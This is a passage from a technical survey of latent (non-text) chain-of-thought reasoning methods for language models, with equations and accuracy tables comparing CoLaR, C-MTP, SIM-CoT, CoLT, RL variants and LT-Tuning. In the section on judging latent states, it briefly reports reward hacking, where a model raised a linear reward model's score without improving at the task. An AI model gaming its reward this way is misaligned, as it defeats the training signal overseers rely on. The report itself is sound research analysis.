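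| Method | Accuracy, % | Average number of latent states or tokens |
|---|---|---|
| CoLaR, two tokens per state | 41.23 | 13.0 |
| C-MTP, two tokens per state | 53.30 | 12.1 |
| The same, without CODI's activation match | 52.12 | 12.1 |
| CODI | 53.03 | 6.0 |
| Written chain | 61.94 | 27.2 |

CoLaR's 41.23% here matches the oracle's 41.23% by coincidence. The oracle used GPT-2 and one average for each whole step, whereas CoLaR's figure comes from a rerun of Tan and colleagues' code on a model about ten times as large. Tan and colleagues reported 40.1% for the same configuration.

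One C-MTP training step takes about half as long as a CODI step, because nothing has to run in sequence. C-MTP also did better than CODI when both had fewer than about 100,000 training examples, and the gap was widest at 12,000.

Yerram and colleagues also claim that C-MTP generalises better to new kinds of problem. Because 100 templates, such as "multiply two numbers, then multiply by a third", cover over half of GSM8k-Aug, they trained on some templates and tested on others. C-MTP won five of the six comparisons. On three-step problems, it scored 42.9% on unseen templates and CODI scored 27.1%. But CODI was also about 15 points behind on the training templates, and on four-step problems it lost a smaller share of its accuracy than C-MTP did when the templates changed. Much of C-MTP's lead therefore seems to come from learning more from a small training set.

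### Is the target at fault, or the regression loss?

At two tokens per state, CoLaR and C-MTP give the model nearly the same inputs and use about the same number of states, but their accuracy differs by 12 points. The activation match accounts for only about one of those points. CoLaR's training on several span lengths is probably not the cause, since Tan and colleagues found that training on a single length gave lower accuracy at almost every length. The main remaining difference is that CoLaR predicts a vector, while C-MTP predicts tokens. At this span length, most of the problem comes from regression (predicting the numbers of a vector directly), because a model can evidently reason with averaged inputs if it has a better way of producing them.

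This isn't true of averages over whole steps, which combine operands and results in one vector. C-MTP's accuracy drops to 40.7% at four tokens per state, and the averaging may be part of the reason.

But longer spans also make another weakness worse. C-MTP samples all the tokens of a span at once, without conditioning any of them on the others. Suppose that a span has three tokens and the pens problem's first step is equally likely to begin 3×12 or 12×3. The best prediction gives 3 and 12 a probability of ½ each in the first place, and the same in the third. Sampling the places separately then gives 3×12, 12×3, 3×3 and 12×12 a quarter of the time each, so half of the results are wrong. A model that writes one token at a time has no such difficulty, because it already knows that it wrote 3 when it chooses the number after the multiplication sign. (Regression toward the average has no difficulty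 with this particular case either, since both correct orders have the same average.)

Yerram and colleagues found errors of this kind when they trained C-MTP on chains written in sentences. The model produced "3*3=99", which they trace to an extra 9 from two-token prediction, and "3*2=6.67", with a stray ".67". The error then becomes part of the next input. In training, the model receives only true averages, so it isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes. On problems that a written chain solves, most of C-MTP's equations were correct at the start of the chain, but fewer were toward the end. This decline was steepest at four tokens per state. On CommonsenseQA, where a slightly wrong word rarely changes the answer, longer spans did much less damage.

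Sampling the tokens of a span in order would restore the missing dependence, but something would have to run once per token, which would lose part of the saving. An easier experiment would measure how much accuracy each weakness loses by giving a trained C-MTP model the true averages for the test problems, leaving out the step that contains the answer. Any remaining accuracy gap to a model that reads the same steps as text would come from the averages, and the rest of C-MTP's shortfall would come from the model's own predictions.

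## What does requiring each latent state to be decodable into text force it to hold?

C-MTP predicts the tokens of a span and builds its next latent state from them. SIM-CoT instead produces the latent state first, feeding the model's own hidden state back as a continuous thought, as in Coconut. A second network must then write out the matching reasoning step from that state. The state can take any form the second network can decode, so nobody has to choose a target vector.

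### The decoder and its loss

Wei and colleagues designed SIM-CoT after examining failed Coconut models, whose states still decoded to numbers but had mostly lost the operators. They add an *auxiliary decoder*, a language model with the same architecture as the main one. For each step, the decoder receives the latent state as its first input, followed by the tokens of the written step, and predicts each token from the state and the tokens before it. The reconstruction loss is

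$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \sum_{k}\sum_{t} -\log q\big(s_{k,t}\mid z_k,\,s_{k,1:t-1}\big),$$

where $s_{k,t}$ is the $t$-th token of step $k$, $s_{k,1:t-1}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $q$ is the probability that the decoder assigns. In the pens problem, the decoder receives $z_2$ and has to write 36−5=31. It can't see the question or the other states, so anything specific to this problem has to come from $z_2$ or from the part of the step it has already read.

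Training adds this loss to the answer loss and any other losses the underlying method uses. The gradient flows back through the decoder into $z_2$ and then into the weights that produced it. Suleymanzade and colleagues call this local supervision because each state has its own target. The decoder isn't needed at test time, so answering takes no longer than with Coconut or CODI. Training takes more computation, because a second model must process every step and the main model still produces its states one after another.

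The experiments differ slightly from the equation. Each written step gets two vectors, as in Hao and colleagues' GSM8k experiments, and the number of states is fixed even though the number of written steps varies between problems. Wei and colleagues report that once the model has reached its answer, the remaining states decode to that answer again, and they leave these states out of their illustrations.

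### A lower bound on what the state holds

Chen and colleagues justify this kind of loss using *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a latent state $z$ and the written step $S$ that it replaces,

$$I(z;S) = H(S) - H(S\mid z).$$

Here $H(S)$ is the *entropy* of the step, the average number of bits needed to specify it, and $H(S\mid z)$ is the average number still needed by someone who knows the state. Suppose that, across a set of problems, the second step is equally likely to be any of eight equations, so $H(S)$ is 3 bits. A state that identifies the equation has 3 bits of mutual information with the step. A state that narrows the choice to two equations has 2 bits, and a state that is the same for every problem has none.

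Calculating $H(S\mid z)$ exactly would require the true probability of every step given every possible state. The decoder supplies an estimate of these probabilities, $q(S\mid z)$, and its average loss can't be lower than the true value:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(S\mid z)\big] = H(S\mid z) + D \;\ge\; H(S\mid z).$$

The term $D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the decoder's. It is never negative, and it is zero only for a perfect decoder. Putting the two formulas together gives

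$$I(z;S) \;\ge\; H(S) - \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(S\mid z)\big].$$

The written steps don't change during training, so $H(S)$ is constant. Every reduction in the loss therefore raises this lower bound by the same amount. In the example with eight equations, a decoder loss of 1 bit guarantees that the state has at least 2 bits of mutual information with the step.

A lower loss doesn't always mean that the state has improved, because the decoder may just have become better at reading it. The bound also ignores how much computation it takes to decode the step from the state, which is a serious problem.

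### The arithmetic a decoder can do itself

If each number and symbol is one token, the entropy of a step like 36−5=31 splits into one term per token:

$$H(S) = H(36) + H(-\mid 36) + H(5\mid 36-) + H({=}\mid 36-5) + H(31\mid 36-5=).$$

The last term is zero because 36−5 has only one correct result. A state that holds 36, 5 and "minus" therefore already has all the information about this step. Adding 31 doesn't increase the mutual information, so a state can maximise it without containing the result.

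The training set-up makes it easy to leave the result out of $z_2$. When the decoder has to predict 31, it has already read "36−5=" from the written step. A strong decoder can do the subtraction in its own layers and get a loss close to zero on that token, even if $z_2$ contains no trace of 31. The decoder is removed after training, so the main model still has to subtract 5 from 36 somewhere before it can answer 62.

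The subtraction is harder to put off at the next state, $z_3$, because the third step, 31×2=62, starts with 31, and the decoder has to predict that number without written operands. A strong enough decoder could still compute 31 from a $z_3$ that holds 36, 5 and 2. In the extreme case, each state could hold the question's numbers and relations plus a step number, and the decoder could solve the problem itself. The mutual information would be just as high, provided the question determines which steps come next.

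A weaker decoder would require the state to hold the result more explicitly, but it could read fewer kinds of state. A very weak decoder would largely determine the vector's form, which is the rigidity that SIM-CoT was supposed to avoid.

Wei and colleagues tested stronger decoders instead. They added decoders of different sizes to CODI with the one-billion-parameter Llama and measured accuracy on GSM8k:

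| Decoder | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| None | 52.7 |
| 1 billion parameters | 56.1 |
| 3 billion parameters | 50.4 |
| 8 billion parameters | 50.0 |

The larger decoders did worse, as the objection predicts, but the objection doesn't fully explain the results. If a strong decoder just did the arithmetic itself, the reconstruction loss would be useless and accuracy should stay near 52.7%, but it fell below that. Wei and colleagues suggest that the one-billion-parameter decoder works better because it comes from the same model as the backbone, so their representations are compatible. The larger decoders are both stronger and less compatible, so this experiment can't separate the two effects. A more direct test would train a very small network to predict 31 from $z_2$ alone, with none of the written step as input.

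### When decodable states don't help

Chen and colleagues added a reconstruction loss to both of their GPT-2 training schemes on GSM8k-Aug, with these results, in percent:

| Training | No reconstruction | Reconstruction, one vector per step | Reconstruction, two vectors per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only loss | 18.3 | 18.2 | not reported |
| Staged training on the remaining written steps | 31.2 | 34.9 | 39.1 |

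With staged training, reconstruction added 3.7 points at one vector per step. The 39.1% accuracy with two vectors is harder to interpret, because the extra vector also gives the model an extra pass through its layers for each step. Chen and colleagues don't report a two-vector version without reconstruction. Hao and colleagues' Coconut, which uses two vectors per step, got 34.1%, so reconstruction probably adds about five points with two vectors as well. When every written token got its own vector, accuracy approached but did not exceed that of the written chain.

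Adding reconstruction to an answer-only loss didn't help. The model still scored about the same as one with no chain of thought, even though it was now trained on the dataset's written steps. Chen and colleagues argue that reconstruction makes information recoverable from a state but doesn't make the model use it. The decoder only needs $z_2$ to hold the second step. The model can still get the answer straight from the question, in which case the states become what they call isolated "memory banks". The gradient was still concentrated on the first state, and it was smaller overall than without reconstruction. They take the smaller gradient as a sign that the two losses interfere, but it could have other causes.

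Their own measurements cast doubt on part of this explanation. If the steps were recoverable from the states but unused, a new decoder trained on the frozen states should have read them easily. Its loss was 0.78 for these states, hardly better than the 0.82 for states from answer-only training, whereas staged training with reconstruction brought it down to 0.38. So the reconstruction loss alone doesn't seem to have made the states very decodable. This may be because decoding $z_3$ as 31×2=62 requires either the main model or the decoder to have worked out the earlier steps, and the model had no easier version of that task to start from.

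Either way, staged training rewards the main model for computing 31 and for learning to read its own states, and the reconstruction loss doesn't. The reconstruction loss rewards the model for keeping 36, 5 and the subtraction in $z_2$. This difference may be why the two losses work better together.

CODI's activation match may play a similar role, since SIM-CoT also works on top of CODI, which has no stages. But even when training includes a target for the latent states, the model doesn't always need them. Cui and colleagues ran their noise test on CODI models trained with and without the reconstruction loss. On GSM8k, the noise cut the one-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy from 56.0% to 10.1% with reconstruction and from 55.6% to 27.5% without it, so reconstruction made the model depend more on its latent states. On ProsQA, the model trained with reconstruction still scored 97.6% with the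 noise, down from 100%, so it had learned to answer without its latent states.

### How much SIM-CoT improves accuracy

Wei and colleagues report large gains over Coconut and smaller ones over CODI. Cui and colleagues later compared SIM-CoT with CODI on the same test and found almost no difference. These are the GSM8k accuracies, in percent, after training on equation chains:

| Model | Base method | Reported by | Without reconstruction | With reconstruction | Written chain |
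|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Coconut | Wei and colleagues | 36.6 | 44.8 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Coconut | Wei and colleagues | 33.2 | 42.2 | 58.4 |
| GPT-2 | CODI | Wei and colleagues | 42.0 | 42.6 | 42.7 |
| GPT-2 | CODI | Cui and colleagues | 43.6 | 42.2 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | CODI | Wei and colleagues | 52.7 | 56.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | CODI | Cui and colleagues | 55.6 | 56.0 | 61.7 |
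| Llama 3.2 3B | CODI | Wei and colleagues | 60.8 | 62.3 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CODI | Wei and colleagues | 61.1 | 64.1 | 71.7 |

On the one-billion-parameter Llama, Wei and colleagues' method scored 56.1%. That is 3.4 points above the 52.7% they got by retraining CODI, but only half a point above the 55.6% that Shen and colleagues originally reported for it. Cui and colleagues used each team's released models where available, so their figures mostly confirm the published scores and don't show how the methods would compare if both were retrained under the same conditions. These results include no similar check by another team for the larger Llama models, where Wei and colleagues ran both methods themselves.

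The gains over Coconut are too large to explain this way, and they carry over to other arithmetic tests. With GPT-2, accuracy rose from 83.5% to 90.8% on MultiArith and from 36.2% to 40.7% on SVAMP. According to Wei and colleagues, the 44.8% on GSM8k was the first result from a trained latent method to beat written chains there. But the lead is 2.1 points, and other papers report up to 44.1% for written chains with GPT-2, so the two approaches are roughly equal.

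Reconstruction therefore helps most when the underlying method gives the latent states little guidance. CODI already trains the states to carry the information the teacher uses just before the answer, so the decoder has less to add.

Yerram and colleagues report that on chains written in sentences, SIM-CoT scored 44.35% and CODI scored 47.82%. The reconstruction loss may be part of the reason SIM-CoT did worse, because it counts every token of the step. In "the owner gives away 5 pens, which leaves 31", the decoder has to predict "owner" and "leaves" as well as the numbers, so training pushes the state to store wording that doesn't help with the answer. CODI's match doesn't require the state to predict every token.

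### Decoding the next step instead

A decoder can also write the step that comes after the latent state. *CoLT* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) does this for the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images. The model reasons in three latent states, each standing for about a third of the written chain. The decoder is a 0.6-billion-parameter model from the same family.

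In the pens problem, the decoder would write 36−5=31 from $z_1$ and 31×2=62 from $z_2$. The first token it has to predict from $z_2$ is then 31, which weakens the strong-decoder objection because the decoder can no longer get 31 from a written "36−5=". It could still compute 31 from a state that holds 36 and 5, but it would have to do so before writing anything. This target resembles the signal from staged training, except that the decoder can't see the question, so $z_2$ also has to supply the 2. The last state, $z_3$, has no next step to decode, so only the answer loss trains it.

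Hu and colleagues add two more losses. The *backward* loss compares the model's latent state with the decoder's final hidden state after the decoder is given the text of an earlier step. The other trains a small network to predict each latent state from the one before. On four of their image-question benchmarks, average accuracy was 63.6% with only the answer loss, 68.0% with next-step decoding added, and 74.8% with all three additions.

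The backward loss is hard to make sense of. As Hu and colleagues write it,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bwd}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\lVert \frac{\tilde h_k}{\lVert\tilde h_k\rVert} - \frac{\mathrm{sg}(h_k)}{\lVert \mathrm{sg}(h_k)\rVert}\right\rVert^2,$$

where $\tilde h_k$ is the decoder's hidden state and $h_k$ is the latent state. The stop-gradient is on the latent state, so this loss can change only the decoder. Hu and colleagues nevertheless report that adding it alone raised average accuracy from 63.6% to 69.3%, the largest gain from any single loss. Without next-step decoding, the decoder has no influence on the main model, and it plays no part in answering questions. So either the code differs from the equation or the gain came from something else. It is therefore hard to say how much of the final result comes from decodability.

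Hu and colleagues found that a larger decoder barely changed accuracy, which rose from 74.8% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.4% at 8 billion. Wei and colleagues' results differ, but the decoders they found harmful were larger than the main model, and none of Hu and colleagues' were. On the same Qwen model, Hu and colleagues' full method averaged 79.1% over eight benchmarks, compared with 74.0% for SIM-CoT and 75.7% for written reasoning.

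### Learning a code first and using it as a label

In SIM-CoT, the main model has to solve a step and make it readable at the same time. Some methods separate these tasks by first training an *autoencoder*, in which an encoder turns a written step into one or more vectors, called a code, and a decoder learns to recover the step from the code. The codes then serve as labels that the main model learns to produce from the question. In the notation $f(z_i)=g(r_i)$ that Suleymanzade and colleagues use, $g$ is now a learned encoder instead of an average of embeddings.

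The first stage is much easier than SIM-CoT's task because the encoder receives the step as input. To make a code for 36−5=31, it can copy the 31 without subtracting. A learned code can also preserve word order, which an average loses.

But this doesn't resolve the strong-decoder objection. A decoder that can subtract can recover the whole step from a code for 36, 5 and "minus". Training a *variational* autoencoder even discourages it from encoding 31, because the training penalty grows with the amount of information in the code, and a separate copy of 31 would add to that penalty without helping the decoder. The main model could then match its label perfectly without having done the subtraction.

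The second stage brings back the midpoint problem from averaged embeddings, because a point between the codes of two good next steps may not decode to anything sensible. *LaDiR* (2025) uses a variational autoencoder to encode each written step as a block of vectors, and a diffusion model to gradually turn random noise into such a code. Different starting noise can lead to different codes, so the model can produce a code for one of the possible steps instead of averaging their codes.

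Latent-SFT, the method in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2026), restricts the codes to weighted mixtures of the model's vocabulary vectors. The main model can then learn its labels as probabilities over tokens, which is close to what it learned in pretraining. Latent-SFT also trains the encoder to produce codes from which the language model can reach the right answer. This makes the labels useful for answering as well as informative about the written chain, which a reconstruction loss alone doesn't ensure. The code for the second step still might not contain 31, because the language model can do the subtraction while it reads the codes, as SIM-CoT's decoder can.

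## Can latent steps be trained without any written reasoning?

The codes in Latent-SFT come from written steps, as do most other training targets researchers have tried. But many problems have a known answer and no worked solution. For those, the training signal has to come from a reward for each answer the model gives, the latent states themselves, or the text of the question.

### Why rewards need randomness

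The answer-only loss needs no written steps either, but on GSM8K it left GPT-2 no better than a model with no chain. Reinforcement learning uses the same answers differently. The model attempts each question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the attempts that scored above average more likely. The basic loss for one attempt is

$$-(R-b)\,\log \pi(\text{attempt}),$$

where $R$ is its reward, $b$ is the average reward of the other attempts at the same question, and $\pi$ is the probability the model gave to that attempt. If every attempt earns the same reward, $R-b$ is zero and the model learns nothing.

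When a model writes its reasoning, its attempts differ because it samples each token. In Coconut and CODI, however, a given question always produces the same latent states. If $z_2$ in the pens problem is 30, it is 30 in every attempt, so training never observes the reward for 31. *LEPO* (2026) also notes that latent methods lose the variety between whole attempts when they stop sampling.

Özeren and Assenmacher applied GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares attempts within a group, to a Qwen model trained with Coconut's stages. They added no randomness to the latent states, so the attempts differed only in the text that followed. They left the latent positions out of the loss because those positions have no token probabilities. Accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, rose from 8.5% to 9.2%. On GSM8K, the share of problems solved within four attempts fell from 29.9%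 to 24.1%. For the version of the model that writes its reasoning, GRPO raised MATH-500 accuracy from 22.0% to 38.7%.

### Adding noise to the latent states

Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, get their randomness by adding noise to each latent state. Their state $z_t$ is an average of all the word embeddings, weighted by the model's probabilities for the next token. They feed a noisy copy back into the model:

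$$\tilde z_t = z_t + \sigma\varepsilon_t, \qquad \log \pi(\tilde z_t) = -\frac{\lVert \tilde z_t - z_t\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is random Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ sets its size, about a third of the typical size of a word embedding. The noise also gives each state a probability that training can raise or lower. Suppose a state were a single number, and the noise changed the model's computed value from 0.5 to 0.8. Training would then move the computed value toward 0.8 if the attempt's reward was above average, and away from 0.8 if it was below average.

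The gradient also doesn't have to pass back through the whole chain, because training treats the sampled noisy states as fixed. This let Butt and colleagues train with up to 512 latent steps, while Coconut used six. They sampled 32 attempts per question and gave 100 points for a correct answer, 10 for a wrong answer in the right format, and nothing otherwise.

Training a three-billion-parameter Llama on GSM8K this way raised its accuracy from 71.4% to 77.2%. The same training with written tokens raised it to 75.9%, and the gap between the two methods is within the variation between runs. The gap was larger with 32 attempts per problem. The model solved 96.8% of problems at least once before training, 97.9% after latent training and 94.1% after written training. So written training reduced the variety of the model's solutions, while latent training mostly preserved it.

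But the models behind these scores wrote their reasoning as ordinary text when tested. Butt and colleagues found that this generally worked better than using latent states at test time, however they had trained the model. Their method therefore uses latent states in training to improve a model that reasons in text. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) also uses mixtures of embeddings to improve training on written chains, and keeps ordinary text at test time.

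The models had already learned from written reasoning and could produce it before this training began, though the training itself needed no reference chains. A probability-weighted mixture of token embeddings is often close to the embedding of the most likely token, so the latent chain initially approximates the text the model would have written.

### Starting from a model that already uses latent states

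*SLPO* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from released Coconut and CODI models and gets its randomness from *dropout*, which switches off a random part of the network's activations. It runs each latent step four times with different parts switched off and fits a Gaussian to the four results. Training then moves the Gaussian's centre toward the states from successful attempts.

*Latent-GRPO* (2026) starts from a Latent-SFT model and adds only positive noise to the weights of its vocabulary mixtures. With ordinary noise, which can be negative, accuracy collapsed during training.

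Rewarding several correct attempts at the same question can also pull the first state toward a midpoint between them, as happens with averaged embeddings, because the attempts may begin with different steps. *Latent-GRPO* avoids this by letting only one correct attempt train the first state. Later states follow different histories, so they are much less likely to conflict. Training was less stable without this rule, especially on harder problems.

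These are the accuracies for a single attempt, in percent:

| Method | Model and test | Before rewards | After rewards | Written reasoning with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without noise, Özeren and Assenmacher | Qwen2.5 1.5B, MATH-500 | 8.5 | 9.2 | 38.7 |
| Dropout, You and colleagues | CODI on Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | 55.2 | 55.3 | not reported |
| Noisy mixture weights, *Latent-GRPO* | Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | 47.6 | 66.3 | 62.3 |

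The dropout method barely changes single-attempt accuracy, but it helps more when the model gets several attempts. With 16 attempts, the CODI model solved 70.3% of problems at least once, up from 67.5%. This gain is useful only if something can pick out the correct attempt.

The *Latent-GRPO* result is much stronger. Its model used about 24 latent states, compared with 111 tokens for the written chain. Averaged over four arithmetic tests, the latent and written versions scored nearly the same, 58.3% and 58.0%. Accuracy in the written run collapsed partway through training, so a steadier run might have done better. On harder problems, with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the latent version scored 80.4% on MATH-500 and the written version 75.2%.

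All three starting models had already learned from written chains of reasoning. This seems hard to avoid, since rewards can only reinforce successes that already happen occasionally. When Özeren and Assenmacher fed an untrained Qwen model its own hidden states, it wrote nonsense. *Latent-GRPO* likewise reports that rewards alone can't reliably start latent reasoning in a model that has only used text.

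*Beyond Imitation* (2026) finds that noise and rewards improved Coconut considerably but gave no stable benefit to SIM-CoT, which was more accurate to begin with. It suggests this is because SIM-CoT's reconstruction loss sharpens the space of latent states, which leaves less room to explore.

### Judging the latent states directly

Like the answer-only loss, a reward at the end doesn't show which latent state caused a wrong answer. One remedy is to train a *reward model*, a small network that predicts from the latent states whether the answer will be right.

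Özeren and Assenmacher trained a linear layer to do this, then adjusted the language model to raise the layer's predictions. This needs no randomness, because the gradient passes directly from the prediction to the latent states. But training was unstable, and MATH-500 accuracy went from 8.5% to 8.4%. When they froze the linear layer, the training loss fell steadily, but accuracy still didn't improve. They attribute this partly to *reward hacking*, in which the model raises its score without getting better at the task. This is easy with a linear layer because it scores a state by $w\cdot z+b$, so adding a positive multiple of $w$ to any state raises the score, whatever the question.

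In *Latent Thinking Optimization*, Du, Dong and Ning (2025) use a reward model only to choose among attempts. They studied Huginn-3.5B, a language model that runs the same block of layers 32 times before producing its output. The first latent state is random noise and each run of the block produces the next, so different noise gives different attempts. They sampled five attempts per training problem, marked each as right or wrong, and trained a classifier to predict the mark from the latent states.

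At test time, their method samples several attempts and accepts each one with probability

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r-r_{\max}}{\beta}\right),$$

where $r$ is the classifier's score for the attempt, $r_{\max}$ is the highest score in the set, and $\beta$ controls how strict the choice is. With $\beta=0.2$, an attempt that scores 0.9 when that is the best score is always accepted, while one that scores 0.5 has about a 14% chance. A very small $\beta$ would always choose the top attempt, which is risky because the classifier makes mistakes.

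The method raised Huginn's GSM8K accuracy from 32.6% to 38.5%, while a majority vote among the attempts reached only 33.3%. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it selects better latent states without teaching the model to produce them.

On SVAMP, the classifier almost always scored a randomly chosen correct attempt higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, yet accuracy rose only from 51.7% to 53.8%. This may be partly because the classifier recognises easy problems, which helps it rank attempts at different problems but not attempts at the same one. It may also be that the attempts at most problems are either all correct or all wrong, so choosing between them rarely changes the result.

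All these rewards require known answers. Butt and colleagues' program compares each answer with the correct one, and Du and colleagues need the correct answers to label attempts for their classifier. Where nobody knows the answer, a person or another model would have to judge the model's answers, and training would reinforce any wrong ones the judge accepted.

### Predicting each state from the one before

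The CoLT method, which also trains a text decoder, includes a loss that needs neither answers nor written steps. Hu and colleagues train a small network $f$ to predict each latent state from the previous one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\Big(1-\cos\big(f(z_k),\,\mathrm{sg}[z_{k+1}]\big)\Big).$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so the loss is zero when every prediction has the right direction.

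The model can reach zero loss without doing any reasoning. If it produces the same vector $c$ at every step of every question, and $f$ returns $c$, then every cosine is 1. The pens problem and the employees problem would have identical latent states.

Hu and colleagues add the stop-gradient to prevent this kind of collapse, but it doesn't remove the constant solution. For example, suppose each state is a single number, the loss is squared error instead of cosine, and $f$ returns its input unchanged. Start with $z_1=0$ and $z_2=1$. Without the stop-gradient, training moves both numbers until they meet at ½. With it, only $z_1$ moves, but it moves to 1, so the states still become identical.

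The stop-gradient changes the path that training takes. The loss can no longer move a target to make it easier to predict, so $f$ has a chance to learn how the states are related before they merge. In image models, combining a stop-gradient with a small predictor has often avoided collapse. But a model that does reach the constant solution gets no gradient from this loss that would move it away.

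Self-prediction can also penalise useful computation. In the pens problem, $f$ doesn't take the question as input, so it can't predict 31 from a $z_1$ that holds only 36. Training could reduce the error by adding the 5 and the subtraction to $z_1$, or by removing 31 from $z_2$. The loss doesn't favour the first solution, because it is computed only from the model's own states.

Hu and colleagues found that adding self-prediction to the answer loss alone raised the average score on four image-question benchmarks from 63.6% to 65.8%. On the same benchmarks, the original model averages 63.9% when it answers directly and 72.6% when it writes out its reasoning. So without the text-based losses, self-prediction closed only about a fifth of the gap between those two scores.

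### Recovering the question

A different test is whether a model can recover the question from the latent state, which would be impossible if the state were the same for every question. *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* (Yuan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) turns this test into a training signal. Its method, ReLAT, needs no answers or written chains because it uses the question itself as the label.

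For each test question, the model first produces 16 latent vectors, each a weighted mixture of word embeddings. The same model then tries to write the question back out from those vectors, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k \log P(q_k \mid z_1,\dots,z_{16},\, q_1,\dots,q_{k-1}),$$

where $q_k$ is the $k$-th token of the question. The gradient flows back through the latent vectors into a small set of added weights. After 16 updates the model answers the question, and the added weights are reset before the next one.

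This loss rewards latent states for keeping information, even if they make no progress on the problem. For the pens problem, latent vectors that copy the question would score perfectly without containing 36 or 31. A state holding only 31, 2 and the instruction to multiply would fail, although it has everything the model needs to answer. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that recovering the question doesn't guarantee correct reasoning, but they call it a necessary check. It is necessary only if the latent state has to replace the question, and here the model can still read the question when it answers.

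They report large gains on AIME, a competition exam with 30 problems a year. On the 2024 exam, the accuracy of the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 rose from 50.0% to 73.3%, or from 15 problems to 22. But 73.3% was the best result from four learning rates they tried on the same 30 problems, and the other three gave between 53.3% and 63.3%.

A control that trained on the question in the same way but bypassed the latent vectors solved 15 problems on the 2025 exam, while ReLAT solved 19. The control also did worse on medical and science questions. These results suggest that sending the signal through the latent vectors matters. However, ReLAT is slower than the ordinary model, taking 1,168 seconds per problem on the 2024 exam compared with 434.

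When ReLAT answers, it starts from the original question and writes its reasoning as text, without using the 16 latent vectors. The gains therefore come from the temporary change to the weights and aren't evidence that the model can reason in latent states.

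## When do latent states become identical, or go unused?

A self-prediction loss can reach zero with latent states that are the same for every question. Other training methods can also produce nearly identical states, and even when the states vary, the model may not use them to answer. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) treats it as a failure in itself when latent states lose their distinct content. It argues that accuracy isn't enough to judge latent states, because people can't inspect them directly.

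### Three failures and how to detect them

Compare the pens problem with a version in which each box holds 14 pens, so the answer is 74 instead of 62. With one latent state per written step, the model could fail in three ways:

| Failure | In the pens example | Measurement that detects it |
|---|---|---|
| States look alike across questions | $z_2$ is almost the same vector for 12 pens and for 14 | Similarity of states at the same position in different questions |
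| States look alike across steps | $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are almost the same vector for 12 pens | Similarity of states within one question |
| States differ but don't affect the answer | The model answers 62 whatever the states contain | Removing, corrupting or swapping the states |

Comparing latent states within one question can't detect states that look alike across questions. For example, a model could produce the same three distinct vectors for every problem. Comparing states across questions doesn't detect when a model repeats one vector three times per problem, if that vector differs between problems. Neither comparison shows whether the answer depends on the states.

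*Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) tested three models that answer questions about images. Latent states at the same position had a high cosine similarity across questions. States within a question grew more alike as the reasoning went on, starting at the second step in one model. The paper concludes that the states encode little about the question.

That conclusion is probably right, but high cosine similarity doesn't prove it. The vectors $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$ have a cosine similarity of about 0.98, yet a later layer could tell them apart using the second component. Latent states may likewise share a large component, such as one that marks their position, and differ in a small component that carries the useful information.

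### States that look alike across questions

In *Latent Thoughts Tuning*, Liu, Min and Cheng (2026) give the clearest report of this failure in a language model. They ran an eight-billion-parameter Llama, trained with Coconut, on twenty test problems with six latent states for each. They plotted the states in three dimensions using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. After two steps, the states from different problems had nearly merged into one point. Liu and colleagues call this *feature collapse*.

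They blame a mismatch between the hidden states the model outputs and the embeddings it normally takes as input. In the smaller Llama models, one matrix serves as both the embedding table and the output layer that scores the next token. A hidden state that strongly predicts "31" therefore tends to point toward the embedding of "31", so feeding it back resembles feeding in that token. Llama 3.1 8B has separate matrices, so its hidden states need not resemble embeddings.

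Their remedy, LT-Tuning, mixes the hidden state $h$ with an average of word embeddings, weighted by the model's own probabilities for the next token:

$$z = \alpha h + (1-\alpha)\sum_w \hat p(w)\,e(w), \qquad \alpha = 0.6.$$

Here $\hat p$ is the model's distribution over the next token, restricted to the most likely candidates. The average is a weighted mean of the embeddings, so it lies within their convex hull. Liu and colleagues prove that the mixture is therefore at most $\alpha$ times as far from the hull as the hidden state was. With $\alpha=0.6$, the distance shrinks by at least 40%.

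The proof concerns the distance to the embeddings, not the distance between two questions' states. In the 8B model, both parts of the mixture come from the same last hidden state, so if two questions produce identical hidden states, their probabilities and mixtures are identical too. Mixing therefore can't separate states that are already identical. It can only help keep states from becoming identical, perhaps because the layers handle familiar inputs better.

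LT-Tuning also changes where the latent states go. Training inserts a few wherever the model gave the next written token a low probability, and leaves the rest of the chain as text. The 8B model still wrote 168 tokens of text per problem, compared with 221 for the model that writes its full chain, so the latent states supplement the written chain more than they replace it.

These are the average accuracies on four arithmetic tests, in percent. Soft Thinking is a method that feeds back only the weighted average of embeddings, without any extra training:

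| Model | Written chain | Coconut | Soft Thinking | LT-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29.9 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.5 | 50.3 | 44.5 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7 | 41.5 | 66.0 | 68.8 |

Coconut gets worse when the model grows from three to eight billion parameters, while every other method improves. (The scores are low for models of this size because Liu and colleagues trained on the 7,473 original GSM8k problems instead of the much larger GSM8k-Aug.) On the 8B model, Soft Thinking scores 24.5 points above Coconut, so most of the recovery comes from leaving out the raw hidden state. Adding it back in a controlled proportion raises the score by another 2.8 points.

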